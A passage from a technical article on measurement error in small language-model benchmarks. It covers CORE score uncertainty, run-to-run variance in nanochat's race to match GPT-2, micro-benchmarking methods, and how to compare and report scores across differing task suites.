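| Standard error of centred accuracy | 0.096 | 0.0066 |
| Effect on CORE | 0.0044 | 0.0003 per entry |

COPA's centred error is more than 14 times as large as HellaSwag's, mostly because COPA has fewer questions and partly because its baseline is higher. The model's centred score of 0.28 on COPA is compatible with a true score anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.47.

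If the errors on different tasks are independent, the error of a 22-task average is

standard error of the average = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + ... + SE₂₂²) / 22

*nanochat-d24-base-champion* (Bl4ckd09, 2026) counts 91,037 questions across CORE's 22 entries. Applying the formula to all 22, again with sampathchanda's scores, gives a standard error of about 0.0064. The model's CORE score of 0.198 therefore has a 95% range of roughly 0.185 to 0.211.

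COPA contributes 47% of that variance but has about 0.1% of the questions. The 273 Winograd schemas and 230 LSAT puzzles together contribute another quarter, and HellaSwag's two entries together contribute less than 1%. Increasing COPA from 100 to 1,000 questions would reduce the standard error of CORE from 0.0064 to 0.0048, while adding any number of HellaSwag questions would barely change it.

The formula understates the error when several questions share a passage, as in SQuAD and CoQA, because a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Both tasks have enough questions that this should have little effect on CORE.

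### Why two models should answer the same questions

An unusually easy set of questions raises both models' scores, so much of the luck cancels when a developer subtracts one from the other. For two models on the same task,

standard error of the centred gap = √((d − g²)/n) / (1 − b)

where g is the gap in accuracy and d is the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the gap.

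Suppose Model A gets 66 COPA questions right and Model B gets 62. They disagree on 20 questions, with A right on 12 and B on eight. The centred gap is 0.08, with a paired standard error of 0.089. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate tests would give a standard error of 0.136. Pairing makes the estimate more precise, but the gap is still smaller than its standard error.

Bl4ckd09's validation losses show the same cancellation. Bl4ckd09 measured the loss of three checkpoints on about half a million tokens and again on 21 million. The smaller sample gave losses that were 0.006 to 0.007 bits per byte too low, an error larger than the gap between the last two checkpoints. But the error was nearly the same for all three checkpoints, so the two samples agreed on the gaps between successive checkpoints to within 0.0003 bits per byte.

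To calculate a paired error, a developer needs to know which questions each model got right. Most papers publish only averages, so readers who compare published scores usually have to use the larger, unpaired error.

### The race to match GPT-2

nanochat's leaderboard provides unusually good evidence about chance in training, because Karpathy published repeated runs. Karpathy, in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), explains the goal. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Entrants on the leaderboard try to exceed its CORE score of 0.256525 in the shortest training time on eight H100 GPUs. The first record took about three hours and cost $73.

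The table combines entries from nanochat's *Leaderboard* with a later one from *Nanochat*, a third-party guide to the code.

| Date in 2026 | Hours | CORE | Lead over GPT-2 | Runs reported | Validation loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | 0.2585 | 0.0020 | 1 | 0.7483 |
| 2 February | 2.91 | 0.2578 | 0.0013 | 1 | 0.7450 |
| 5 February | 2.76 | 0.2602 | 0.0037 | 1 | 0.7465 |
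| 3 March | 2.02 | 0.2571 | 0.0006 | 7 | 0.7185 |
| 9 March | 1.80 | 0.2690 | 0.0125 | 5 | 0.7181 |
| 14 March | 1.65 | 0.2626 | 0.0061 | not stated | not stated |

For the record of 3 March, Karpathy replaced the training text with ClimbMix, a dataset from NVIDIA, and trained a 24-layer model seven times with the same command. The scores, in ascending order, were 0.25119, 0.25373, 0.25489, 0.2568, 0.25732, 0.2584 and 0.26765. Four of the seven beat GPT-2. The standard deviation is 0.0052, so the standard error of the mean is 0.0052/√7 = 0.0020.

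The mean of 0.25714 exceeded the threshold by 0.0006, which is less than a third of the mean's standard error. That margin is also smaller than the 0.0009 that one more correct COPA answer adds to CORE. Without the highest score, the mean would have been 0.2554 and the command would have failed. If the true margin is 0.0006, it would take nearly 300 runs to reduce the standard error to half the margin.

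These runs are good evidence that the new recipe produces models at about GPT-2's level on CORE, but very weak evidence that its average score is higher than GPT-2's. The evidence for the time saving is much stronger. Training time fell by 27% from the previous record, and if the recipe's true mean were slightly below GPT-2's score, a little more training would probably make up the difference.

### How the project responded

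Karpathy accepted the record because the mean score had passed, and published all seven scores. Reordering the training text files could slightly improve results, and the default order was among the worse ones. This surprised Karpathy, who planned to investigate it later, because the documents had already been thoroughly shuffled. All seven runs used the default order, so their spread omits some of the variation a developer would see across different orders.

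nanochat also requires entrants to report validation loss, because CORE is "a little bit noisy". On unchanged text, Karpathy considers the loss a smoother guide to relative performance. It could not help with the record of 3 March, since the change of dataset had also changed the validation text.

For the next record, Karpathy shortened training further and ran the new command five times. The mean score was 0.2690, more than five standard errors above GPT-2's score if individual scores varied as much as before. That lead was large enough to allow another cut in training time, but Karpathy chose not to make one because the validation loss was only just below the previous record's.

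The mean CORE score rose by 0.0119, about four times the standard error of the difference, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the gain. The loss improved by only 0.0005, so the changes may have helped more with CORE's tasks than with predicting text in general. The scores of the five separate runs would make this easier to judge.

By 14 March the record was 1.65 hours, with a CORE score of 0.2626. If that score comes from a single run, it is only a little more than one standard deviation above the threshold.

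An OpenAI training contest has a stricter rule. According to the contest's documentation on Mintlify, a new record must improve the loss by at least 0.005 nats, or about 0.0072 bits per byte, with enough runs to show the improvement at p < 0.01. If there were no real improvement, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 times. The organisers waive the requirement for changes that only make the same training run faster. Under a rule like this, the 3 March record would not have counted as beating GPT-2, though it might have counted as training faster.

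### What the seven runs imply for other comparisons

If two models each have one training run and the standard deviation is 0.0052, their CORE scores need to differ by about 0.015 to be two standard errors apart. The necessary gap falls to 0.007 with five runs each and to 0.005 with ten. Li and colleagues' AskLLM filter scored 0.011, or 1.1 points, higher than using no quality filter. By this standard, a lead of that size between single runs could be luck, but DCLM-Baseline's 7.4-point lead over C4 is too large to be luck.

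These thresholds are rough. With only seven scores, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.012, and the highest score accounts for two-thirds of the measured variance. Models of other sizes or trained on other data may also vary by different amounts.

Repeating a run is practical at this scale. Karpathy's seven runs took about 113 GPU hours, while a single DCLM run with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens takes about 3,700. A developer who cannot repeat runs can estimate the variation from small models or, as Heineman and colleagues did, from a model's late checkpoints.

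A single passing score is even weaker evidence if it was picked from several runs. A command with a true mean of 0.250, clearly below GPT-2, and a standard deviation of 0.0052 has about an 11% chance of passing on each run, so someone who tried it seven times would have slightly better than even odds of at least one pass. Similarly, if a developer tested ten equally good datasets once each and picked the best, its score would be about 0.008 above the average.

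Choosing a checkpoint can go wrong in a similar way. Bl4ckd09 trained a 910-million-parameter model on one consumer graphics card and compared three points in its training:

| Training step | Validation loss (bits per byte) | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| 615,173 | 0.9081 | 0.1494 |
| 820,230 | 0.9199 | 0.1514 |
| 1,025,288 | 0.9244 | 0.1440 |

Bl4ckd09 chose the middle checkpoint, which has the highest CORE score. Its lead over the first checkpoint is 0.0020, equivalent to about two COPA questions, which is almost no reason to prefer it. Its validation loss is also clearly worse than the first's. There is a stronger case against the last checkpoint, which is behind on both measures.

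### Chance in the solved examples

Karpathy's seven runs provide little information about how the choice of solved examples affects scores, because a fixed random seed gives every model the same ones. A different seed would change the prompts for the 15 CORE entries that use examples, and some models might benefit more than others.

The effect is probably modest on large tasks, because nanochat draws new examples for every question, so lucky and unlucky draws tend to average out. Even in OLMES, which uses the same examples for a whole task, Pythia-1B's accuracy on OpenBookQA varied by only 2.8 percentage points across the prompts Gu and colleagues tried. After centring, a change of that size on one task would move CORE by 0.0017.

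Developers can measure how much a score varies with the choice of few-shot examples, without more training, by testing the same model with several seeds that select different examples. Using the same examples for both models removes some of the luck from a comparison, but one model may still do unusually well with those examples. Averaging over several sets of examples reduces that risk.

### Testing on fewer questions

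Running all of CORE takes time that a developer might prefer to spend on training, especially when scoring many checkpoints. nanochat has a setting that limits the number of questions per task, although leaderboard entries must use all the questions.

A limit of 500 questions per task would reduce CORE from 91,037 questions to 9,345. For sampathchanda's model, the standard error would rise only from 0.0064 to 0.0079, because the small tasks that cause most of the error would keep all their questions. The shortened score would typically differ from the full one by about 0.005, roughly the same as the variation between Karpathy's runs. That difference is acceptable for following a training run, but too large for comparing models with close scores.

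Other methods choose the questions more carefully. tinyBenchmarks, which Maia Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, relies on the results of models that someone has already tested in full. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate the ability of each model and the characteristics of each question. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, give the underlying equation:

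P(model m answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ·θₘ + βᵢ))

Here θ describes the model's abilities, α describes how much the question depends on each ability, and β describes how hard the question is. tinyBenchmarks groups questions with similar α and β and keeps the most typical question from each group. A new model answers only these questions, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group. A more elaborate version also estimates the new model's θ from its answers and uses it to predict the model's results on the remaining questions.

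In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) examined how reliably a subset of a benchmark shows which of two models is better, which is a different problem from estimating one model's score. They defined the minimum detectable difference as the smallest gap on the full benchmark at which a subset ranks the two models correctly at least 80% of the time. They used published results from 366 models on MMLU and 470 on three other benchmarks, and repeated the selection 50 times with different models and questions.

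With ten MMLU questions, the smallest detectable score difference was 20 percentage points for random selection and 12.5 for tinyBenchmarks. Anchor Points, which groups questions by how similarly models' confidence varies across them, did best, but no method could reliably separate models less than 3 points apart on MMLU or 3.5 on MMLU-Pro. With around 250 questions, random selection did about as well as the other methods, and all of them could detect differences of about 2 points.

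Anchor Points lost its advantage as the subsets grew. When it selected 1,000 questions, almost half of its groups contained a single question, while the largest tenth of the groups contained half of the benchmark. A few selected questions therefore represented many others, and the method did worse than random selection.

Results for models of one size are more relevant to developers of small models. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, the minimum detectable difference was at least 5 points, and 51% of the pairs differed by 5 points or less. With 1,000 questions, it was usually 2 points, and 21% of the pairs were still too close to rank reliably. A short test was better at identifying the top model than at ordering those in the middle, because the top model was far ahead of most others.

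An 80% standard is also fairly lenient, since guessing gives 50%. If the errors are roughly normal, getting 95% of the comparisons right would require gaps about twice as large. Two versions of a training recipe often differ by less than 2 points on a task, so even a subset of several hundred questions may be too small to compare them.

### Random subsets and regression

Random selection works well on average but occasionally produces large errors. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 70 benchmarks, 44 of them text benchmarks. The table shows the average error on the text benchmarks, in percentage points, when estimating a model's full score from part of the test.

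| Share of questions | Random | tinyBenchmarks | BestRand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.37 | 7.45 | 6.27 |
| 5% | 4.60 | 4.94 | 3.92 |
| 10% | 3.17 | 3.26 | 2.67 |
| 20% | 2.11 | 2.26 | 1.73 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.45 | 0.85 |

BestRand, their own method, tests a few inexpensive models on a larger pool of questions and draws many random subsets of that pool. It keeps the subset on which the models' scores come closest to their scores on the whole pool. This mainly reduces the risk of an unrepresentative subset, and only the inexpensive models need extra testing.

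Ling and colleagues trace the occasional large errors to similarities between models. Models often find the same questions hard, so a subset with too many easy questions raises all their scores together. Testing more models does not help, because they all share the error. For a subset of k questions from a benchmark of N, the typical error in one model's score is

cσ, where c = √((N − k) / (k(N − 1)))

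and σ is the standard deviation of the model's scores on individual questions. It follows from their assumptions that the typical error in the gap between two models is

cσ√(2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. With 500 of HellaSwag's questions and σ near 0.5, the error in a single score is about 2.2 points. If the correlation is 0.8, the error in the gap is about 1.4 points. The similarity that makes absolute scores unstable makes comparisons more reliable, provided that both models answer the same subset. The errors in the table therefore exaggerate the danger for a developer who only wants to know which model is better.

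Bowyer and colleagues focus on how to predict a model's full benchmark score from its answers to a subset of questions. They fit a regression to the results of models already tested on the whole benchmark, rather than averaging the answers. The regression can also include pairs of questions, since getting both right may be more informative than the two answers separately. They choose questions whose answers are closely related to the full score but overlap little with one another. With 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, combining this regression with this way of choosing questions gave smaller errors and better rankings than tinyBenchmarks or Anchor Points on tests marked right or wrong.

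With very few earlier models, the method's choice of questions becomes unreliable. The method also tends to overestimate models near the bottom of the range and underestimate those near the top, and Bowyer and colleagues advise against using it for models much weaker or stronger than the earlier ones. A regression fitted to a public leaderboard would therefore be a poor choice for a 500-million-parameter base model. A developer planning a hundred small runs could test the first 30 in full and use them to predict the rest, with occasional full tests to check the predictions. For a handful of runs, several hundred random questions per task would be simpler.

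### Deciding whether Model A beats Model B

The following procedure suits a comparison between two training recipes when the developer can test both models.

1. Before testing, choose the tasks, the prompt format, the number of training runs and the smallest lead that would affect the decision. This prevents the developer from adding runs until one recipe happens to win.
2. Give both models the same questions and solved examples, and save every answer. Repeat the test with a few other draws of examples and average the scores.
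3. Calculate the centred gap and its paired standard error for each task. The suite's gap is the mean of the task gaps, and its question error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, divided by the number of tasks.
4. Train each recipe several times. The training error of the gap is √(s_A²/k_A + s_B²/k_B), where s is the standard deviation between runs and k is the number of runs.
5. For a claim about this suite alone, compare the gap with the training error. For a claim about ability more generally, first combine the two errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This slightly overstates the total, because some luck in training also affects the question error.
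6. Accept a lead of more than twice the error. Require a larger lead if A is the best of many candidates, or test it again with new training runs.
7. Recalculate the gap without each task in turn, to see whether the result depends on one of them.

In Karpathy's records of 3 and 9 March, for example, the later recipe leads by 0.0119 on CORE. The training error in this difference is about 0.003 if both recipes vary equally, so the lead is easily large enough to call the later recipe better on CORE. Calculating the question error would require the models' individual answers. If it were 0.005, the combined error would be about 0.0059 and the lead would be almost exactly twice that, which makes the broader claim of better ability borderline.

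When a lead fails the test, the developer can treat the models as tied and choose the one that is cheaper to train. More training runs will resolve the comparison only if the training error is larger than the question error. If the question error is larger, as it might be here, the developer needs more questions, first in small tasks such as COPA.

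## Comparing models that were tested on different tasks

Developers of small models often compare their model's average benchmark score with one from another report. This can mislead when the averages cover different tasks, even if every score is accurate. For example, two hypothetical models, X and Y, might both be tested on HellaSwag and PIQA with the same prompts, but the third test might be ARC-Easy for X and ARC-Challenge for Y.

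| | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.65 | | 0.667 |
| Model Y | 0.62 | 0.77 | | 0.40 | 0.597 |

Model Y is ahead on both shared tasks, where it averages 0.695 to X's 0.675. Its overall mean is still 0.07 lower because it was tested on ARC-Challenge, which is harder than X's ARC-Easy. Centring the scores corrects for guessing but not for difficulty. Both ARC tests have four options and therefore the same baseline, so X still leads after centring, by 0.50 to 0.41. The choice of ARC test matters a great deal for small models. sampathchanda's model scores 31 points higher on ARC-Easy than on ARC-Challenge, so swapping one for the other would move a three-task average by 10 points.

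*nanochat d24* (2026), the model card of a 24-layer chat model, compares two models that were tested on different tasks. It uses ChatCORE, which nanochat's code calculates by averaging a chat model's centred scores over six tasks. The card reports a ChatCORE of 32.7% for the 24-layer model after its first round of fine-tuning and 8.8% for an official 20-layer model. It notes that the 32.7% leaves out HumanEval, but it also has no result for the official model on SpellingBee, a spelling test on which the 24-layer model scores 79.7%. SpellingBee contributes 15.9 of the 32.7 points. On the four tasks with results for both models, the centred means are 21.0% and 9.0%, which reduces the 24-layer model's lead from 24 points to 12.

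### What recent reports have in common

Four reports from September and October 2026 show how much task lists vary. *MoME* (2026), which adds a lookup memory to language models, and *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an effort to build an open search agent, both use CORE. The other two are *IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a 654-million-parameter model for robots and cars, and Kapl and colleagues' comparison of looped and depth-grown models.

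| Report | Tasks | Solved examples | Multiple-choice format |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MoME* | CORE's 22 entries | 0, 3 or 10 | mainly cloze |
| *Project Greenhouse* | CORE's 22 entries, with up to 500 questions each, plus MMLU and MMLU-Pro | 0, 3 or 10 on CORE | mainly cloze on CORE |
| Yang and colleagues | 19 tasks: 12 general, 2 maths, 2 code, 3 Chinese | 0 to 8 | letters |
| Kapl and colleagues | 5 multiple-choice and 3 generation tasks | up to 8 on GSM8K | cloze |

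MMLU appears in three of the four reports, though at least two of them use different formats for it. CORE and the IronLLM suite share seven datasets, about a third of each list. The next table gives the shot counts for these datasets and the raw accuracy of two similarly sized models: sampathchanda's, which was tested on CORE, and IronLLM-0.6B before fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Shots, CORE | Shots, IronLLM | sampathchanda's model | IronLLM-0.6B |
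|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 10 | 0 | 65.2 | 79.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10 | 0 | 33.9 | 64.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 10 | 8 | 26.4 | 61.9 |
| PIQA | 10 | 0 | 69.0 | 71.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 0 | 0 | 37.2 | 75.0 |
| HellaSwag | 0 and 10 | 0 | 44.5 | 52.7 |
| Winogrande | 0 | 0 | 52.6 | 57.3 |

The two suites use the same number of shots only for OpenBookQA, HellaSwag and Winogrande. On those three, CORE scores ordinary text while Yang and colleagues score option letters, so no dataset is tested the same way in both suites.

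IronLLM-0.6B's lead ranges from 2 points on PIQA to 38 on OpenBookQA. Its developers trained it on 6.2 trillion tokens, far more than people usually use to train a nanochat model of this size, so it should be well ahead. Nobody can tell from these scores how much of the 38 points comes from better training and how much from seeing the options.

The difference in format is easy to miss. The results table in *IronLLM* labels these tasks "PPL", for perplexity, which covers both the cloze and the letter format. Only the appendix explains that the final scores use letters. Yang and colleagues used the cloze format to follow early training, because letter scores on MMLU and two Chinese exam sets stayed near 25% and the curves of two training runs kept crossing. They switched to letters for the finished model, which they considered closer to practical use. Both choices are defensible, but as a result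 even one team's early and final scores on the same task aren't comparable.

### Rerunning every model

The most reliable remedy is to retest all the models with the same software, tasks and prompts. Yang and colleagues did this for three competing models, Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3.5-0.8B and MiniCPM5-1B, so differences within their table can't come from one team using five examples and another using none.

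A shared set-up can still favour one model. Yang and colleagues refined some prompts and chose the solved examples for written-answer tasks more carefully, to make the scores less sensitive to wording. That is sensible, but a developer who adjusts prompts while watching one model's results may end up with prompts that suit that model. Biderman and colleagues recommend using the same prompts for every model and disclosing how much work went into them.

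Rerunning the tests also requires the right version of each model. IronLLM-0.6B beats MiniCPM5-1B on 17 of the 19 tasks, including GSM8K, by 21 points. But MiniCPM5's developers have only released a base model from before a later stage of training. Yang and colleagues state this clearly in a footnote, but anyone who copies the numbers without it will compare a finished base model with an unfinished one.

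Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers cannot test many of the models that papers use for comparison, because industrial laboratories never released them. Access through a paid service is a poor substitute, because the company can change or withdraw the model. Biderman and colleagues estimate that at least hundreds of studies became impossible to reproduce when OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002 in January 2024. Copying published scores is much harder to justify for small models with public weights, since testing another model takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train one.

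### Keeping only the shared tasks

If two reports used the same set-up for some of their tasks, a reader can compare the models on those tasks and ignore the rest. In the opening example, this gives a correct comparison on HellaSwag and PIQA. Using that comparison to judge the models' general ability assumes that the shared tasks represent the others.

The IronLLM results provide a test of this assumption, because every model took all 19 tasks. These are plain means of the published scores:

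| Model | All 19 tasks | The 7 datasets also in CORE |
|---|---|---|
| IronLLM-0.6B | 51.6 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.5 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 49.7 | 66.6 |

Qwen3.5-0.8B ranks first of the three models on the seven datasets shared with CORE, but last on the full list. About 70% of IronLLM-0.6B's lead over it on the full list comes from GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH, neither of which is in CORE. The gaps on the seven shared datasets are so small that they could be due to chance, so those results don't establish an order.

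The tasks two reports share depend largely on what is popular, which favors multiple-choice tests of commonsense and school science. Comparing models only on shared tasks therefore tends to exclude tasks that require written answers. This would have hidden most of the advantage that Kapl and colleagues found for their 3-billion-parameter looped model over the standard model, because it was concentrated in the three generation tasks. The depth-grown model did better than the standard model on both multiple-choice and generation tasks.

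Comparing three or more models two at a time can produce a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This can happen without any mistake in the results if each pair shares only one test and that test is different for each pair, such as a reading test for A and B, a maths test for B and C, and a quiz for C and A. Ranking the models requires tasks that all of them were tested on, and the number of these tasks tends to fall as more models are added.

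### Refusing to give an average

A suite can also prevent the problem by giving no overall score when a task is missing, as DCLM's scoring script does. In its worked example with OLMo-1B, 23 of the 53 tasks have results. The script calculates CORE because all 22 CORE entries are present, but in place of EXTENDED it prints "N/A due to missing tasks" and the names of the 30 missing tasks. *Evaluation Scripts*, a guide to nanochat's code, shows a similar rule for ChatCORE, which the software calculates only after running all six tasks. The 24-layer model's five-task score must therefore come from a changed rule or a separate calculation.

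This is safer than the Gauntlet's practice of dropping the affected category and averaging the rest. It also prevents a developer from raising the average by leaving out a task on which the model does badly. But it protects only the named score. In the OLMo-1B example, the same script also prints a mean of 0.266 over the 23 available tasks, in a field labeled only as "aggregated" results. Someone looking for a single number could mistake it for the suite's average.

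The rule also doesn't detect results that are present but wrong. OLMo-1B's zero on SQuAD, probably caused by a faulty test, counts as a valid result. If OLMo-1B had scored 24% on SQuAD, as sampathchanda's smaller model did, its CORE score would be 0.011 higher. A zero from a broken test should be treated as missing, but someone has to look at the task scores to notice it.

An average is still useful when a model lacks one score out of 53, because the other 52 contain nearly all the information. It is sensible to report this partial average without the suite's name and to publish the task scores, so that readers can compare models on the tasks they share.

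### Estimating the missing scores

In the opening example, Model Y has no ARC-Easy score. X's three scores add up to 2.00 and Y's two shared scores to 1.39, so Y would have the higher mean if it got more than 0.61 on ARC-Easy. One way to estimate the missing score is to add the usual gap between the two ARC tests to Y's 0.40 on ARC-Challenge.

| Source of the gap | Average gap | Estimated ARC-Easy score for Y | Mean for Y | Higher mean |
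|---|---|---|---|---|
| sampathchanda's model and OLMo-1B, tested on CORE | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.70 | Y |
| The five models in the IronLLM results | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.64 | X |

Which model comes out ahead depends on the choice of reference models. The five models in the second row answered with letters and were given no solved examples, and all of them scored higher on ARC-Challenge than Y. If Y's score came from CORE's set-up, the first row would be the better guide, though two models are very few to rely on. Regression and item response theory depend on the same assumption, that the missing score is related to the known scores as it was in the reference models.

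That relation can break down badly. *Project Greenhouse* gives these scores for three models:

| Model | CORE | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project's standard model, 3.3 billion parameters | 0.458 | 0.493 | 0.178 |
| Project's bidirectional version | 0.339 | 0.453 | 0.187 |
| nanochat-d34, 2.2 billion parameters | 0.338 | 0.257 | 0.115 |

The last two models have practically the same CORE score, so any estimate based on CORE alone would give them the same MMLU score. Their actual MMLU scores are almost 20 points apart, and nanochat-d34 is barely above chance. The bidirectional version is unusual because it can also use the text that follows a word, while CORE's tasks assume a model that reads only forwards. But estimates tend to be needed for unusual models too, and the same problem can occur with an ordinary design, as it did with Qwen-2, whose CORE score did not reflect its strength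 on other tasks.

In January 2026, Karpathy used some estimated scores to compare nanochat models with the GPT-2 and GPT-3 series. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, so outsiders can't run CORE on it as they can on GPT-2. According to Blockchain News' *nanochat miniseries v1 scaling laws and compute optimal llms*, Karpathy calculated the CORE scores for GPT-2 and estimated those for GPT-3. Kostov's (2026) summary, *Nanochat miniseries (Karpathy's discussion on GitHub)*, lists both sets under one heading without mentioning that one is an estimate, so a reader would naturally trust them equally.

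Any estimate of GPT-3's CORE score relies on published results that don't follow CORE's set-up. With CORE's baseline, for example, GPT-3's BoolQ score is -0.04 without solved examples and 0.41 with several. Using one instead of the other would change the CORE estimate by 0.020, more than the difference between the best and worst of Karpathy's seven identical training runs. Comparisons with GPT-3 on CORE should therefore include a margin of error.

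Anyone who publishes an estimated score can measure its likely error by hiding a reference model's known score, estimating it from the other scores, and repeating this for each reference model. This test is less reliable the more the reference models differ from the model with the missing score. An estimate is accurate enough to place a model roughly on a chart, but a lead of one or two points over an estimated score is weak evidence that a model is better.

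### One suite name, several sets of scores

Two scores with the same suite name can also differ because the suite has changed. DCLM's scoring code distinguishes two versions of CORE. When it updates an old results file, it moves the existing score to a field for version 1 and stores the new one under the plain name "Core". A "Core" score copied before the update is therefore a different measurement from one copied afterwards.

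Scores also differ between teams' copies of the software. According to *Evaluation Scripts*, nanochat's results roughly match the reference results on every CORE task except SQuAD, where nanochat gets 31% and the reference is 37%. The developers had noticed the gap but not found its cause. It lowers CORE by 0.06/22, or 0.0027. Three of the six leaderboard records that beat GPT-2 did so by less than 0.0027.

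Those records are probably safe from this fault. *pretraining priors d26 base*, a model card for another nanochat model, states that GPT-2's score of 0.2565 comes from the same software, so the fault should lower both scores, though not necessarily by the same amount. That doesn't hold when a nanochat score is compared with one of the CORE scores published by Li and colleagues. The random baselines are a larger problem, since using nanochat's instead of DCLM's raises OLMo-1B's CORE score by 0.026 even when the model's answers are the same.

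*Project Greenhouse* shows a good way to check a set-up before relying on it. It ran its version of CORE on seven models with published scores, and every result came within 0.011 of the published one. Its version used at most 500 questions per task, which typically moves a score by about 0.005, so the largest difference across the seven models is not far from what the shorter test alone would produce. The check rules out a large fault in the average, but a 6-point error on one task, like nanochat's on SQuAD, would change the average too little to notice and would only show up if the scores were compared task by task.

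The rule for long prompts can change which questions count. nanochat truncates a prompt that exceeds the model's limit, whereas Bl4ckd09 skipped such questions and reported skipping five out of 91,037, all in language identification. That is far too few to affect the score, but for a model that can read only 1,024 tokens at once, skipping might remove many of the ten-shot questions with long passages, and the model would then be taking a different test.

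### What makes a score reusable

A suite's name and an average don't give another developer enough to work with. Biderman and colleagues recommend publishing the full evaluation code and the exact version that produced the results, because the prompts printed in papers are often wrong or tidied up for human readers. Combined with the problems above, their advice leads to the following list:

- The exact model, including the checkpoint and how the team chose it. *Project Greenhouse* released the checkpoint with the highest CORE score, which was 0.004 above that of the final model, and disclosed both facts.
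- Every task, with the version of the dataset and the number of questions used, skipped or missing.
- The number of solved examples, how the software selects them and the random seed.
- The format and the score for each task. "Perplexity" is too vague if it could mean either letters or full answers, and a correction for answer length needs stating too.
- The raw score and the random baseline for every task, as well as the rule for averaging them.
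- The origin of every rival's score. Readers need to know whether the team reran the model, copied the number or estimated it, and a copied score needs the details of its own set-up.
- The likely error from the choice of questions and from training. *pretraining priors d26 base* reports CORE scores of 0.2485 and 0.2471 for two versions of a model, gives a spread of about 0.0165 between runs and tells readers not to treat the difference as an effect.
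- The model's answer to each question, or the probabilities of the options. Other developers can then try a different scoring rule and calculate paired errors without running the model again.

*MoME* covers several of these points briefly. Its appendix lists each CORE task with its shot count and type. It also describes the software, which shuffles the questions with a fixed seed, takes the baselines from a metadata file and gives every task equal weight. Readers can use these details to tell which other scores might be comparable.

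Raw scores are more useful than centred ones because a centred score depends on a baseline that the reader may not have. On CommonsenseQA, sampathchanda's centred score of 0.0796 means 26% of the questions right with nanochat's baseline, but would mean 45% with the baseline implied by DCLM's results for OLMo-1B. If a team has room for only one table beyond its overall average, it should publish the raw score, shot count and format for each task. Such a table would have let a reader find Model Y's lead in the opening example, where only the means were reported.
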